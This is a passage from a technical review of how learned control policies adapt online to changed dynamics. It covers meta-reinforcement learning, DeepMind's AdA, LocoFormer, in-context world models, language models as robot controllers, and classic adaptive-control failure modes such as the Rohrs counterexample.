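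In VariBAD (Zintgraf and colleagues), a recurrent encoder updates the belief at every step, and the policy receives the whole belief distribution rather than one sample from it. The policy can therefore learn to act differently when it is uncertain, for example by testing the floor. A decoder network helps train the encoder by predicting all the episode's states and rewards, including future ones, from the belief. Without the decoder, VariBAD reduces to RL².

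Zintgraf and colleagues compared strategies on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal and 15 steps per trial. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells systematically and can take the best route by the second trial. Thompson sampling picks a possible goal, walks straight to it, then picks another, often crossing the same cells again. Thompson sampling needed six trials to match an agent given the goal's location, whereas VariBAD needed three. In simulated running tasks, VariBAD and RL² adapted during the first trial, but PEARL performed well only from the third. However, Rakelly and colleagues found that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods.

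Neither belief is reliable when the dynamics fall outside the training range. Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder to update the belief incorrectly and the policy to be unable to interpret the unfamiliar belief that results. They suggest using the decoder's prediction errors as a warning, although VariBAD doesn't run the decoder after training.

### Learning from recorded experience

Transformers, which read a long context directly, have increasingly replaced recurrent networks in meta-reinforcement learning, according to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). Some are trained by reinforcement learning, as in RL², and others by imitation from recorded data.

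Laskin and colleagues' algorithm distillation (2023) takes the second approach. It trains a transformer to predict the next action in complete records of a conventional algorithm learning many different tasks, from its first attempts to its final skill. To predict well across a whole record, the transformer has to reproduce the algorithm's improvement as well as its individual actions. On a new task, the transformer acts, adds the results to its context and improves from trial to trial with its weights frozen.

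Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional algorithms learn slowly, so records of their learning are long and take substantial resources to collect and model. Their method, ICEE, trains a transformer on sets of trials that need not show any improvement. Each trial has a label showing whether it earned more reward than all the earlier trials in its set. During use, the system always sets this label to "yes", which prompts the transformer for actions likely to beat its previous best. In small grid worlds, ICEE learned new tasks in tens of trials, compared with hundreds for the earlier in-context method.

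Decision pretraining, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses expert labels instead. As *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes it, the transformer receives a new state and a record of exploration in the task, and learns to give the best action for that state. In that study, a fixed exploratory policy collected the records, so the transformer didn't have to decide how to explore.

When a task requires exploration, a network trained on expert labels has no examples of it to learn from, because the expert knows θ and never needs to test anything. Ortega and colleagues had already identified this limitation. On the uncertain floor, half the expert's initial labels are "run" and half are "walk carefully". A network that learns these proportions and samples its actions from them behaves like Thompson sampling. RMA's second phase and RAPTOR's imitation training have a similar limitation.

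### Does the policy need to observe reward?

The methods differ in what they change during use and in whether they need to observe reward there.

| Method | What changes in use | When | Is reward observed in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Recurrent state | Every step | Yes |
| MAML | Policy weights | After one or more trials | Yes |
| GrBAL | Weights of the dynamics model | Every step | No, but the planner needs a reward function |
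| ReBAL | Recurrent state of the dynamics model | Every step | No, but the planner needs a reward function |
| PEARL | Belief about the task | After each trial | Yes |
| VariBAD | Belief about the task | Every step | Yes |
| Algorithm distillation | Context | Every step | Yes |
| Decision pretraining | Context | When new experience is added | Yes |

In a bandit problem, reward is the only evidence about the task. When Wang and colleagues withheld it from their network, performance fell to chance. When the dynamics change, the way the body moves also provides evidence. If the reward is a known function of states and actions, observing it does not change the belief about θ. RMA's quadruped and OpenAI's hand both adapted without receiving reward as an input. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) proposes a reward-free approach to in-context learning with transformers.

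Many of the standard tests provide little evidence of how well a policy adapts to changed dynamics. Five of PEARL's six locomotion benchmarks varied only the goal, such as the direction or speed of running, and so did three of VariBAD's four. The remaining benchmark in each set randomized the physical parameters of a simulated walker. Some of the direction benchmarks had just two tasks, forwards and backwards, so a policy could succeed by working out which of two familiar tasks it faced.

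Research continues to combine the approaches; *METTA* (2026), for example, adds memory to test-time adaptation. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent and LocoFormer extend memory-based training to much larger and more varied sets of tasks. Kirsch argues that most meta-learning research has produced methods that learn very quickly on tasks similar to those in training but generalize poorly to significantly different ones. In experiments with transformers, he found transitions from memorizing training tasks, to identifying which familiar task they faced, to learning new tasks more generally. Memory capacity was one of the crucial factors.

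## How far do large in-context agents adapt?

Most of the policies described so far adapt to a few hidden numbers, such as payload and friction, or identify which of a few familiar tasks they face. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (AdA) with RL²'s multi-trial objective on a far more varied pool of 25 billion tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). AdA's network has 353 million parameters, compared with about 2,000 in RAPTOR's policy.

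### Hidden rules in XLand

AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. The world contains simple objects, such as cubes, spheres and pyramids, in three colours. Every task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward for as long as it meets the goal.

Each task also has its own production rules, which replace certain objects with others when they meet a condition. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The simulator can hide all or part of a rule from AdA. Carrying a sphere to a cube then has different results in different tasks, so the hidden rules are part of θ, just as friction and payload are for a walking robot.

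The task Wrong Pair Disappears requires AdA to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and a second destroys the objects needed to make it. If AdA triggers the wrong rule, it can't succeed in that trial. The world then resets and AdA keeps its memory, so a mistake ruins at most one trial. The world doesn't reset for a real robot that breaks something while exploring.

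Each training episode had one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. AdA received its latest reward and the number of trials left, so it could tell how much time remained to benefit from exploring. Its memory was a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps and can attend to them later. In the main experiments, AdA could use information from up to 1,800 steps back, or about four minutes.

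Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so a curriculum selected tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. It kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of future reward were most wrong in the last trial, when AdA should already have worked out the rules. AdA trained only on these tasks, and new tasks continually replaced those with smaller prediction errors. The training tasks grew more complex as AdA improved, although the curriculum didn't select for complexity directly.

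### AdA's results on new tasks

The DeepMind team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, none of which had appeared in training. They varied the number of trials and scored AdA on its reward in the last trial, relative to a version that had trained further on the test tasks. More trials raised the score on over 80% of the tasks, and the second trial brought the largest gain. With only one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt across trials had not made its first attempts worse.

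The last-trial score leaves out reward lost to exploration in earlier trials. In the icy-floor example, testing the floor would score higher than walking carefully even with only two trials, although walking carefully would then earn more in total.

AdA trained on at most six trials per episode but kept improving up to 13, then stopped. Duan and colleagues' maze policy, which trained on two trials, got no faster after the second. When AdA trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory to match, it continued to adapt in episodes of more than half an hour.

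These tasks were unseen only in that they were new draws from the training distribution. Their rules combined familiar shapes, colours and relations, such as touching or being near. The team therefore also wrote 30 tasks by hand that required clearly different kinds of behaviour, and compared AdA with 100 human players, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. People can't erase their memory between episodes, so each player had only one episode on a given task, with a fixed number of trials between one and eight.

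AdA and human players both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few trials. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the players reported lag in the game. "Human timescale" in the paper's title refers only to learning within an episode, not to AdA's training, which amounted to more than a century of play.

People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One was Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and human demonstrations did not overcome this limit of AdA's training tasks. The failure suggests that AdA had learned to discover which familiar objects combine, but not to find a new use for an object. AdA also solved a task with fully visible rules that people could not, probably because it required difficult movements.

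Demonstrations helped AdA on the median hand-written task, even though its training had never included them. When an expert network controlled AdA's body during the first trial, AdA scored higher in the later trials than it did without help, though not as high as the expert.

### Model size, memory and task variety

The DeepMind team trained variants of AdA to find out what made adaptation possible. Most comparisons used one training run per variant because the team had seen little variation between runs.

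A plain recurrent network with the same total number of parameters as a Transformer-XL version barely improved its score with extra trials. Adding attention over 64 stored activations closed most of the gap between the two. Recurrent networks had worked for OpenAI's hand and for RAPTOR, where the policy could summarize the hidden dynamics in a few numbers. In XLand, a network may need to recall a particular event from minutes earlier, such as which two objects vanished when they touched, and attention makes that easier.

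Larger networks scored higher, and the benefit grew with the number of trials. The transformers ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters, not counting the rest of the network. Size helped most at the 20th percentile of test scores, which measures performance on the harder tasks. However, the largest transformer did worse than one with 23 million parameters when both trained from scratch. It did better only after spending the first 4 billion training steps partly imitating a smaller, already trained network.

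Longer memory also helped most when AdA had several trials. Scores on five trials kept improving as the memory's reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps and the shorter reach already covered the whole episode. The team suggests that the network can use directly available activations more easily than information passed through several layers.

Finally, the team compared pools of 200 million and 25 billion training tasks. Networks of the same size scored higher on new tasks when trained on the larger pool, and the larger network gained more. This suggests a large network is more likely to overfit a small pool, learning solutions specific to its training tasks instead of a general way to explore. Increasing any one of the three factors may therefore do little unless the others increase too. For example, lengthening the memory without training on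 more trials did not improve performance over long episodes.

### LocoFormer

AdA chose commands in a video game 7.5 times a second and could always start another trial. In September 2025, the robotics company Skild AI published LocoFormer, which applied a similar method to robot locomotion. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled designs. They also randomized mass, inertia, motor control gains and joint limits over wide ranges.

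LocoFormer receives no description of the body it controls. All robots share a fixed list of joints, and each uses only the ones it has. Each training episode began with a period of random length in which the robot could fall and restart repeatedly, and ended with one final trial. LocoFormer kept its memory after each fall, and reward from every trial counted toward the training objective.

Like AdA, LocoFormer uses a Transformer-XL. It can attend directly to the previous 255 steps, or about five seconds. The stored activations from those steps also carry information from earlier ones, so with six layers it can draw on up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. RMA's module, by comparison, received half a second of history.

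Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots it had not trained on. Each robot had to move towards a random goal in 1,000 environments with rough ground, and a score of 1 meant it covered the whole distance. The table shows the average score for each type of robot.

| Robots | LocoFormer, at once | LocoFormer, after 5 s of practice | Recurrent policy | Policy given the body's geometry | Expert trained on that robot |
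|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bipeds | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Three quadrupeds | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Two wheeled robots | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| All ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Some of these robots had features missing from the generated ones. The Berkeley Humanoid's hip roll and hip yaw joints are both angled downward, while the generated bipeds had at most one such angle. LocoFormer still scored 0.98 on it without practice. Five seconds of practice helped most on TRON1, a biped without ankles, raising the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

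The recurrent policy trained the same way as LocoFormer did badly, particularly on bipeds. This agrees with AdA's result, but it doesn't show that a recurrent network can't represent a good solution. RAPTOR's recurrent policy learned by imitation after reward-only training had failed, and Liu and colleagues didn't report trying imitation.

The table also doesn't show how much LocoFormer's long memory contributed, because the policy given the body's geometry differed from LocoFormer in having both that information and a memory of only 64 steps. A version of LocoFormer with a short memory and no body description would be a cleaner comparison. We also don't know how much of the 0.96 came from adapting during the trial and how much came from a way of walking that suits many bodies. Wiping the memory partway through, as OpenAI did with its robot hand, would help separate these two effects.

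Another simulated test doubled the training ranges for the randomized parameters. If each range doubled in width and the simulator drew values uniformly, any one parameter would still be within its training range about half the time, but few robots would have every parameter in range. Liu and colleagues gave LocoFormer different amounts of time to practise, then measured how long the robots stayed up over six seconds, with 50,000 episodes for each setting. All four types of robot stayed up longer after more practice, and performance kept improving over several seconds of history. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier policies stop improving after a few hundred milliseconds.

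This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the scores on the ten robots, because the same frozen network did better with more experience of the body. It is also evidence about conditions outside the training range, although the sampling method left many individual values within that range.

### Single demonstrations

Liu and colleagues also put LocoFormer on real robots and changed their bodies in ways that would defeat most controllers. These tests, like the one with severed legs described earlier, were single demonstrations, for which they gave no success rates:

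- **Locked knee.** They fixed one knee of a walking quadruped in place. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and began walking on the other three legs after two or three seconds.
- **Stilts.** They lengthened a robot's legs well beyond the proportions used in training. It took a few unsteady steps before settling into a regular gait.
- **Third attempt.** They ran LocoFormer on a biped with no ankle motors, which is very hard to balance. It fell in its first trial but walked steadily in the third, even when they pushed it or added weight.

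Training included no three-legged robots, so the locked knee was a new kind of change in body plan. But training varied the joint limits widely, and a joint with a very narrow range behaves much like a locked one, so LocoFormer may have trained on something similar.

The third attempt has a different weakness as evidence, because a policy with no memory between trials might also fall twice and then succeed by chance. Comparing a series of third attempts with the memory kept to a series with it erased would settle this. Until then, the best support comes from the simulated TRON1, whose score also rose with practice and was measured across 1,000 environments rather than in one run.

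Training LocoFormer, a general policy, took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot. Divided across 100,000 robots, that is about 0.005 times as much per robot.

### World models that adapt in context

AdA and LocoFormer learn to act directly. A world model instead predicts the result of each action, and a separate planner chooses which one to take, as in GrBAL. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained world models that, unlike GrBAL's, adapt with frozen weights.

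The context is a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the image that followed. Given a new image and action, the network attends to these records and predicts a compressed version of the next image. In MechanismGrid, one of the test worlds, an agent on a 17-by-17 grid with obstacles can move up, down, left or right, or wait. Hidden rules can rotate its commands, blow it south or make it bounce off walls.

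Yan and colleagues trained the models on nine rules, one at a time, and tested them on ten pairs of rules acting together, so correct predictions required combining effects that the models had only seen separately in training. Without context, the models predicted the agent's next position correctly in 31.6% of cases. With 256 transitions from random actions in context, accuracy rose to 69.3%.

In separate tests, Yan and colleagues altered the records but kept the same models and tasks to find out what the models used from the context.

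| Context | Correct predictions (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| Correct rules, same map | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| Correct rules, different map | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Actions moved to the wrong records | 40.2 | 7.4 |
| One correct record, repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| Correct records in reverse order | 69.1 | 42.3 |

The models evidently learned about the dynamics from the context, since records from a different map were as useful for prediction as records from the same one. Context recorded under the wrong rules was worse than no context, which is the same danger as a policy remembering the wrong sign of b in the scalar system.

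Reversing the records made no difference because the network's output does not depend on their order. This insensitivity to order would be a problem if the rules changed partway through a task, as it is for PEARL, but the rules stayed fixed in these tests.

The agent chose its actions with the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure. It sampled 128 sequences of four actions and used the world model to predict their results. A second trained network scored each result by estimating its distance to the goal. The search then sampled new sequences resembling the best 16 and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. The agent took the first action and searched again. Researchers wrote this explicit optimization process, and it runs outside the trained world model.

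Another test resembled the scalar system with an unknown sign. In PointMass, the agent pushes a mass towards a goal, and a hidden gain multiplies each push. Training used gains of −3, −2, 2 and 3, so the same push could move the mass in either direction. Yan and colleagues tested gains of −4 and 4, which had larger magnitudes than the training gains but the same signs. With 256 transitions in context, success rose from 22% to 48% at −4 and from 10% to 53% at 4. Context therefore helped the models with gains outside the training range, although they still failed in about half the tasks.

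Average accuracy can hide a serious failure. In one test, Yan and colleagues trained models on gates for odd-numbered rows and for columns, but withheld a similar "row gate" rule that blocks sideways moves on even-numbered rows. Adding 256 transitions raised accuracy under the withheld rule from 66.8% to 87.3%. But in the cases where the gate should have stopped the agent, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, and the models usually predicted that the agent would pass through.

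Random actions on such a map should include many blocked moves, so the context probably contained the evidence the models needed. Ordinary moves were more common, so the models may have learned from them that commands worked normally and then treated the gate as open. A model can therefore adapt to most of a new rule and get worse at the part it needs to avoid an obstacle.

### More training can help less

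Yan and colleagues also studied how the benefit of context changed with training compute. In MechanismGrid, 256 transitions made almost no difference to the smallest model's accuracy but added 34.5 percentage points for the model trained with the most compute. In KeyDoor, where the agent must also collect a key to open a door, the benefit grew by 75.7 points. The smallest models had the same records as the larger ones but hadn't learned to use them.

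Navigation improved less steadily. In MechanismGrid, the gain in success rate from context rose to 45.9 percentage points at an intermediate amount of training, then fell to 26.6 at the highest. Yan and colleagues replaced the learned distance estimate with exact distances and a more reliable way to read the model's predictions. Success rates improved, but the gain from context still fell at the highest amount of training.

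The likely cause is overfitting to single rules. Late in training, the models' prediction error kept falling on familiar rules but rose on unseen pairs in five of the six runs examined. The accuracy measure didn't reveal this because it depended only on which possible next position was closest to the prediction, and that position can still be correct when the prediction is less precise. The lost precision may matter more for a planner that feeds each prediction into the next.

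These models were small, with fewer than 800,000 parameters, and worked in simple simulated worlds. Most of the scaling results also rest on one training run per compute budget. Yan and colleagues' MechanismGrid models had only nine rules to learn from, however long they trained. A greater variety of tasks might reduce overfitting, as it did in AdA.

### Successors in 2026

Several newer systems increase the amount or variety of experience a policy can use. *Vintix II* (2026) scales up decision pretraining to tasks from robot locomotion to driving and heating and ventilation control. An earlier system trained by algorithm distillation adapted well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. *Vintix II* reports substantially better results on new tasks.

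*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, describes RopeFormer, a policy closer to LocoFormer. With its weights frozen, RopeFormer adjusts how it spins and whips unfamiliar ropes based on how a rope responded in earlier trials.

A policy given a longer history won't necessarily use it to infer the dynamics. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot policy that receives its recent observations and actions as context. A robot's next action usually resembles its last one, so the policy could do well in training by copying its most recent actions. A policy that does this appears to use context but fails when the situation changes and the last action is no longer a good guide.

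*RoboTTT* (2026) extends the history to 8,000 steps. It stores the history in "fast weights", a part of the network that keeps changing during use, so choosing an action doesn't take more computation as the history grows. After watching one video of a person doing a task, the robot succeeded in six of ten trials, while the comparison methods failed every trial. Because some weights change, this is not in-context adaptation in the strict sense used here. Imitating a person is also a different problem from coping with a heavier load.

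### General language models as robot controllers

Researchers have now connected the latest large language models, the best-known in-context learners, directly to robots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model received camera images and chose where each hand should move, without any training on these tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, while the best of the 40 specialized robot policies on the public leaderboard scored 19.3%. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same controls.

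This is a strong result for a model that was not built as a robot policy, but it measures performance on new tasks rather than adaptation to new dynamics. Adding one demonstration of the task to the context brought no overall benefit across 340 matched comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also disturbed some trials and found cases where the model corrected its actions after seeing what had happened. They chose these examples by hand, and the model could have been responding only to the new state, as a memoryless policy does when it reaches again for an object that has moved.

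Learning to use an unfamiliar body over repeated attempts would be better evidence. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had five successive attempts to guide a simulated walking robot over an obstacle course. The robot became more stable and got further, but never reached the goal. This improvement doesn't show that the model inferred the robot's dynamics, because in some of the paper's studies the written guidance or controller settings also changed between attempts.

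Speed is another obstacle. A 30-second walk required 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours of computation. The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot that lost its balance would fall before the model responded.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can follow an unusual rule, such as stacking objects in a particular order, after reading it or watching a video. One version also changes physical properties such as friction, but it replaces the robot arm and table at the same time. With written rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in five of 15 tasks in the original setup and five of 17 in the changed one. With video, it succeeded in four of 15 and two of 17. These samples are too small to show how much the change mattered, and the context explained the task's rule rather than the new physics.

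On the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about the robot tasks' rules but completed only about 20% of the tasks. Likewise, a language model might correctly report that a floor is slippery but fail to adjust the robot's steps.

*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that many earlier language-model systems depended on robot demonstrations or pretrained control policies, so they provide limited evidence that the language model itself can adapt to changes in a physical process. A direct test would keep the task and robot the same, change only a hidden quantity such as friction, and compare the model's actions with and without the history that reveals it. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

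Some systems use a separate component to estimate physical properties. In Cicek and Er's *CoRAL* (2026), a language model writes the objective for a motion planner, and a second model that interprets images makes a rough estimate of an object's mass and friction. Conventional system identification then corrects the estimate as the robot makes contact. *RoboAda* (2026) places the inference outside a frozen robot policy. It compares the robot's motion with its commands, evaluates several explicit hypotheses about the body, and adjusts how the robot carries out the policy's plan. The method more than doubled average success across five image-based policies when the physics changed.

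## Where does online adaptation fail?

An adaptive policy needs timely, relevant evidence about the current dynamics, and training that prepared it to use that evidence. It can fail because the dynamics are unlike anything in training, its evidence is outdated or no longer in memory, the machine breaks before the policy adapts, or smooth operation provides too little information about the dynamics. Control engineers encountered several of these problems decades ago and have proved results about some of them.

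### Dynamics outside the training range

A belief state can only divide its probability among the possibilities it starts with. In the scalar system, suppose training covered b = 1 and b = 2, the true value is 3, and there is enough noise that the data never fully rule out either value. Every push moves x further than either value predicts, but the prediction from b = 2 is closer, so each push raises its odds. The probability of b = 2 approaches 1, although its predictions stay wrong.

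A policy that treats new dynamics as the closest ones it saw in training can sometimes still recover. If it settles on b = 2, it pushes by −x/2, which gives x(t+1) = (1 − b/2)·x(t), where b is the true value. When the true b is 3, the policy overshoots but still halves the distance at each step. When it is 5, the distance grows by 50% a step. RAPTOR's policy showed a mild version of this failure when it flew an overpowered simulated quadrotor at the wrong height.

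Even a perfect estimate may not help, because the policy must also respond to it correctly. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker with a load at one of three positions, then tested them with the load at positions inside and outside that range. Policies that received the load's true position scored 31, against 92 for policies that didn't. Mráz and Biedenkapp think the policies that received the position had overfitted to the three training positions.

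The proposed remedy is to vary the parameter during each training episode, for example in a wave, a steady drift or sudden jumps. The table shows average scores across all test values.

| Task and varied parameter | Fixed in training, hidden | Fixed in training, visible | Varied in training, hidden | Varied in training, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (its length) | 410 | 429 | 463 | 468 |
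| Two-legged walking (load position) | 92 | 31 | 131 | 151 |
| Car racing from images (sideways load position) | 104 | −86 | 592 | −35 |

The results for varied training come from the best of many schedules, selected by these same scores, so they probably overstate the benefit. A simpler explanation for the benefit is that a schedule that sweeps through a range exposes the policy to parameter values between the fixed ones. Mráz and Biedenkapp instead credit the order of experience, because pole-balancing policies visited about the same share of possible states, 6.5% to 6.8%, under every schedule. But their count left out the parameter itself, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation. None of these policies had memory, and every test kept the parameter fixed. Varied training may make policies more robust, but these tests don't show that it helps them adapt to a change during use.

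### Outdated evidence

When a motor fails partway through a run, the policy's memory still describes a working motor. How long this error lasts depends on whether the policy allows for changes in the dynamics. Suppose a robot has walked for 500 steps, and each step provided 0.1 nats of evidence that the motor works, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. A policy that treats the dynamics as permanent reaches odds of e⁵⁰ to 1 that the motor works. After the failure, it needs another 500 steps of equally strong evidence just to bring the odds back to even.

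Now suppose the policy allows for a 0.4% chance at each step that the motor's condition has flipped. (The simulator for RMA's quadruped redrew its parameters at this rate.) Before each new piece of evidence, the probability p that the motor works becomes

p ← 0.996·p + 0.004·(1 − p)

This small correction keeps the odds that the motor works from rising above about 26 to 1, and after the motor fails, the odds return to even in 26 steps. The drawback is that the policy never assigns more than about a 96% probability to the motor working.

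Training only on fixed dynamics does not reward a network for learning this correction. That may be part of why OpenAI's robot hand never fully recovered its performance after a joint broke mid-trial.

Run and Ding classify such problems by three questions, whose answers can combine freely.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Reward, dynamics, observations, the effects of actions, instructions or tools, the mix of tasks, the source of demonstrations, or the time and memory available |
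| How does the change unfold? | Abruptly, gradually, in recurring modes, by adding new situations, in a seasonal cycle, or adversarially |
| How can the agent detect it? | From an explicit signal, from the results of its actions, from evidence with several explanations, from delayed feedback, or from unreliable signals |

The motor failure changes the dynamics abruptly, and the agent can detect it only from the results of its actions. If a policy succeeded when a message announced each change, that would be weak evidence that it can handle the motor failure, because reading a message is a different skill from inferring a fault.

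The survey's central idea is context validity. A record c in the context C is valid if it improves the expected return under the current dynamics:

value of c = E[return using C] − E[return using C without c]

Having records can be worse than having none, as it was when Yan and colleagues gave their world models records made under the wrong rules. But an old record may still be useful if the conditions it describes return.

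Run and Ding report no experiments of their own, but they identify a common gap in training data. Even a dataset with thousands of tasks may never put conflicting evidence in the same context window, so a policy trained on it can learn to identify a task without learning to discard evidence when the task changes. They recommend training on windows that span a change, and testing whether a policy drops outdated evidence and whether it can reuse old evidence when earlier conditions return. A policy that remembers only the last few steps could pass the first test but fail the second. They also recommend reporting recovery time after each change, since average return can be high even when a policy takes a long time to recover.

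### Runs longer than memory or training

A short memory does little harm when the evidence keeps recurring. A heavy crate affects a robot's every step, so RMA's module can detect it from the last half second of data. But if an agent in XLand triggers a rule that destroys two objects and then forgets what happened, it may have to repeat the mistake to learn the rule again.

A longer memory can also slow a policy's response to new evidence. Suppose a transformer has learned to give each record made after the dynamics change four times the weight of each earlier one. With 50 new records and 200 old ones, the new records receive half the total weight. In a longer run with 950 old records, the same rule gives the 50 new ones only 17%.

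Compressing the history can also cause failures. Run and Ding point out that a summary can omit the rare event that marked a change, and that outdated information is hard to remove from a compressed recurrent state. To find the cause of a failure, they suggest running the same sequence of changes with the full history, with only recent history, and with a history cut exactly at each change. If the exact cut restores performance, old evidence caused the failure.

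The measured effects of running a policy past its training length vary. Duan and colleagues' maze policy became slightly slower, AdA improved for a while and then stopped improving, and RAPTOR's policy kept flying, probably because flight continually provides the new evidence it needs.

### Falling before adapting

A robot may fail before its policy has time to adapt. Suppose a robot's balance error grows by 10% at each step while the policy acts on the wrong belief, and the robot falls once the error has grown tenfold. The robot falls at step 25, but the policy that allows for motor failures needs 26 steps to bring its odds back to even.

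One possible protection is a safety shield, a component that checks actions before the machine carries them out. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added one to a frozen policy that had trained to respect a safety budget. Each unsafe event, such as hitting an obstacle, has a cost, and each trial has a budget for the total. The shield works as follows:

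1. Several trained networks read the context and predict the future cost of each candidate action. The shield uses the highest prediction.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the remaining budget to get a margin m.
3. If m is negative, it multiplies the action's weight by eᵐ. An action that would overspend by 2 keeps only 14% of its weight.

All the networks stay frozen, but their predictions change as context accumulates.

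The shield improved both safety and performance in two of five simulated tasks. In a grid world with hidden obstacles, it cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the return from 0.62 to 0.90. For a four-legged robot with an unfamiliar target speed, the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the return rose by 31%. For a two-legged runner, the shield made the robot much safer but reduced its return by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that large prediction errors made the shield too cautious in that task.

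The shield gave no such protection at first in the other two tasks, where a simulated point robot and a simulated car each had to find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. The obstacles were nearer the edges of the arena than in training. In both tasks, the policy with the shield initially had higher costs than the policy alone, along with higher returns. It became safer than the policy alone only from the third trial for the point robot and the second for the car. A likely reason is that the shield uses the same context as the policy, so at the beginning it has no better information about where the obstacles are.

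The budget also applies to the average over all trials, so a policy can stay within it even if the robot falls and breaks a leg in the first trial, provided later trials are safe enough. Kwon and colleagues prove a lower bound on the margin one step ahead, reduced by the errors of the learned predictions, but they state that this doesn't certify the whole closed loop as safe. Their tests varied goals, obstacles and target speeds rather than physical dynamics, so they provide only indirect evidence about falls under an unfamiliar load.

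### Too little information

A system that is working well can hide what the controller would need to know later. Add a second unknown to the scalar system:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

Suppose the next state is a·x + b·u, with a = 1 and b = 1, and the policy applies u = −0.5·x. Then x halves at every step. It would also halve at every step if a = 0.25 and b = −0.5, because 0.25·x + 0.25·x = 0.5·x. The policy therefore can't learn even the sign of b from this smooth recovery, however long it lasts.

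If the policy adopts the wrong pair, it will calculate that u = 0.5·x should bring the system to zero in one step, but x will instead grow by 50%. Because the policy is now pushing differently, the data from this failure finally separate the effects of a and b. Adaptive controllers can show long calm periods interrupted by sudden oscillations, which engineers call bursting.

The classical safeguard is persistent excitation, a requirement that the system's signals keep varying enough to identify every parameter. Let φ(t) be the vector (x(t), u(t)). There must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, from every starting time t,

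Σ φ(i)·φ(i)ᵀ ≥ α·I, summed from i = t to t + T

Here I is the identity matrix. The condition requires φ to vary by a minimum amount in every direction within every window. Under u = −0.5·x, φ always lies on the same line, so no positive α satisfies the condition. Small independent pushes would satisfy it but would also disturb the motion.

Whether online adaptation fails also depends on the amount of excitation. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), an adaptive system's signals stay bounded if the excitation is large compared with the disturbance. For some systems and disturbances, certain signals make the adapted parameter diverge.

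Another option is to freeze the controller's parameters once the average error has stayed below a threshold for a sustained period, as *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for whole classes of linear systems. The proofs assumed that the designer knew a limit on the system's complexity and how many times one must differentiate its output before the input appears. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also lists knowing the sign of the input's effect among the ideal conditions.

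Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed how easily these guarantees can fail in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. In their example, the designer assumes the system is dx/dt = −x + 2u, but each command first passes through a small lag, which fades about 15 times faster than the system's own motion and barely affects slow signals.

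The simplest of their failures has a target of zero and a sensor that always reads 3 too high. With y as the sensor reading, the controller reduces to

u = −K·y, with dK/dt = y²

As K grows, the reading settles near 3/(1 + 2K), which shrinks but never reaches zero. K therefore keeps growing, at a rate of about 9/(1 + 2K)².

Without the lag, the system would be stable for every positive K, but with it, the loop becomes unstable when K passes 17.0. By the growth equation, K takes about 800 seconds to reach that limit from its starting value of 0.65. In the simulation, the output also stayed at a constant error for a long time while K rose, and then the system went unstable. A sensor error half as large would take four times as long, but a persistent error of any size would eventually destabilize the system.

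The controller can also fail with a perfect sensor. When the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the loop delayed the signal by half a cycle, so corrections arrived with the wrong sign, reinforced the error, and made the system unstable. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

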